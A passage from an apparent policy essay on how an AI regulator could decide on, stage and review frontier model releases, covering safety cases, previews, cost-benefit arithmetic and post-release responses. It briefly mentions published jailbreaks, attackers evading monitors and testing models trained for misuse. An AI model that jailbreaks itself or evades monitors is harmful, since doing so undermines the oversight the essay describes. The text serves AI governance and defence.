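Safety cases have failed in other fields. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people involved had assumed it was safe anyway and treated the document as paperwork. Haddon-Cave also criticised the independent adviser. An AI regulator should therefore have a separate team argue against release, and require the deciding official to answer the team's main objections in writing. The regulator can still use fixed pass marks for risks that have reliable tests.

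### Options between yes and no

An official can often fix a specific problem without holding back the whole model. If the grid attack depends on the model controlling other computers for hours, the developer could release the model without that feature. Security firms that need the feature for legitimate work could get it through verified accounts. The testers should then try the restricted version, because users may find a way to restore the feature.

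A limited preview, like the one OpenAI gave GPT-5.6, can reveal accidental failures that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that even limited use by the company's own staff exposed new kinds of failure that its existing tests had missed. The company paused access and built new tests from what it had learned. But a preview without incidents is weak evidence that a model resists jailbreaks, since trusted partners are not usually trying to misuse it. The preview also needs an end date and a list of results that would allow a wider release, or it may turn into an indefinite ban.

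Delaying a release does not by itself make a model safer, so an agency that orders a delay should specify the repair or test to be done in that time. The order should lapse if the agency does not do its part.

### The cost of each mistake

Suppose 5 of every 100 frontier models are dangerous, and a review catches four of them but also wrongly blocks a tenth of the harmless ones. For every 100 models, it will block 13 or 14, including nine or ten harmless ones. If each block costs $500 million, the total is about $6.8 billion. The reviews are worthwhile if the four dangerous models would otherwise have caused more than about $1.7 billion of damage each. A model that helps start an epidemic could easily cause more damage than that.

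The calculation leaves out how easily officials can correct a mistake. A harmless model that fails can go on sale a few weeks later after a second test. Officials can also withdraw a dangerous hosted model, but they can't withdraw published weights, so the same evidence may justify hosting a model but not publishing its weights.

Officials may also become too cautious, because the public will blame them for a disaster but will rarely notice a useful product that never appeared. Developers and politicians will press them to be more lenient. Publishing how many models an agency blocks, and how many of those it later clears unchanged, would help outsiders judge whether it is too strict.

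### After release

A model can become more dangerous even if its developer changes nothing. Someone may publish a jailbreak, or write better software for running the model as an agent. Solaiman pointed out that good surrounding software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. A clearance should therefore name the version, safeguards and tools it covers, and the agency should respond to changes in proportion to what they affect:

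| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| A small update leaves the screening score unchanged | The developer records it; the agency retests a random sample |
| Someone publishes a jailbreak, or the developer weakens a safeguard | New safeguard tests within days, with the affected abilities restricted meanwhile |
| New tools or outside software let the model do much more | New tests of the abilities involved |
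| The screening score or the total of later training passes a stated limit | A full review |
| A serious incident or near miss occurs | A check of the safety-case claim that failed; a full review if the release depended on it |
| The developer plans to publish the weights | A full review without safeguards, including training the model for misuse |

Incident reports are most useful when officials can compare them with the original reasons for release. If an attacker evades the monitors for three days, the claim that staff can stop an attack within an hour no longer does much to justify release, even if nobody was hurt. The developer should have to report such near misses, and the agency should warn other developers whose models may have the same weakness.

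Withdrawing a hosted model also hurts companies that have built products on it, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026. A developer could prepare by keeping its previous cleared model ready as a replacement and by practising smaller steps, such as turning off one tool. The agency should say in the withdrawal order what the model must pass to return. Withdrawal cannot take back anything users have already obtained, such as working attack code.

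After a model's weights are published or stolen, websites can remove their copies and cloud companies can refuse to run the model, but anyone who already has a copy can keep using it. A developer that wants to publish weights could first offer the model as a hosted service for several months, so that jailbreaks and misuse come to light while the developer can still switch the model off. If a danger appears after publication, the agency can only make attacks harder, for example by helping grid operators fix the flaws that the model can exploit.
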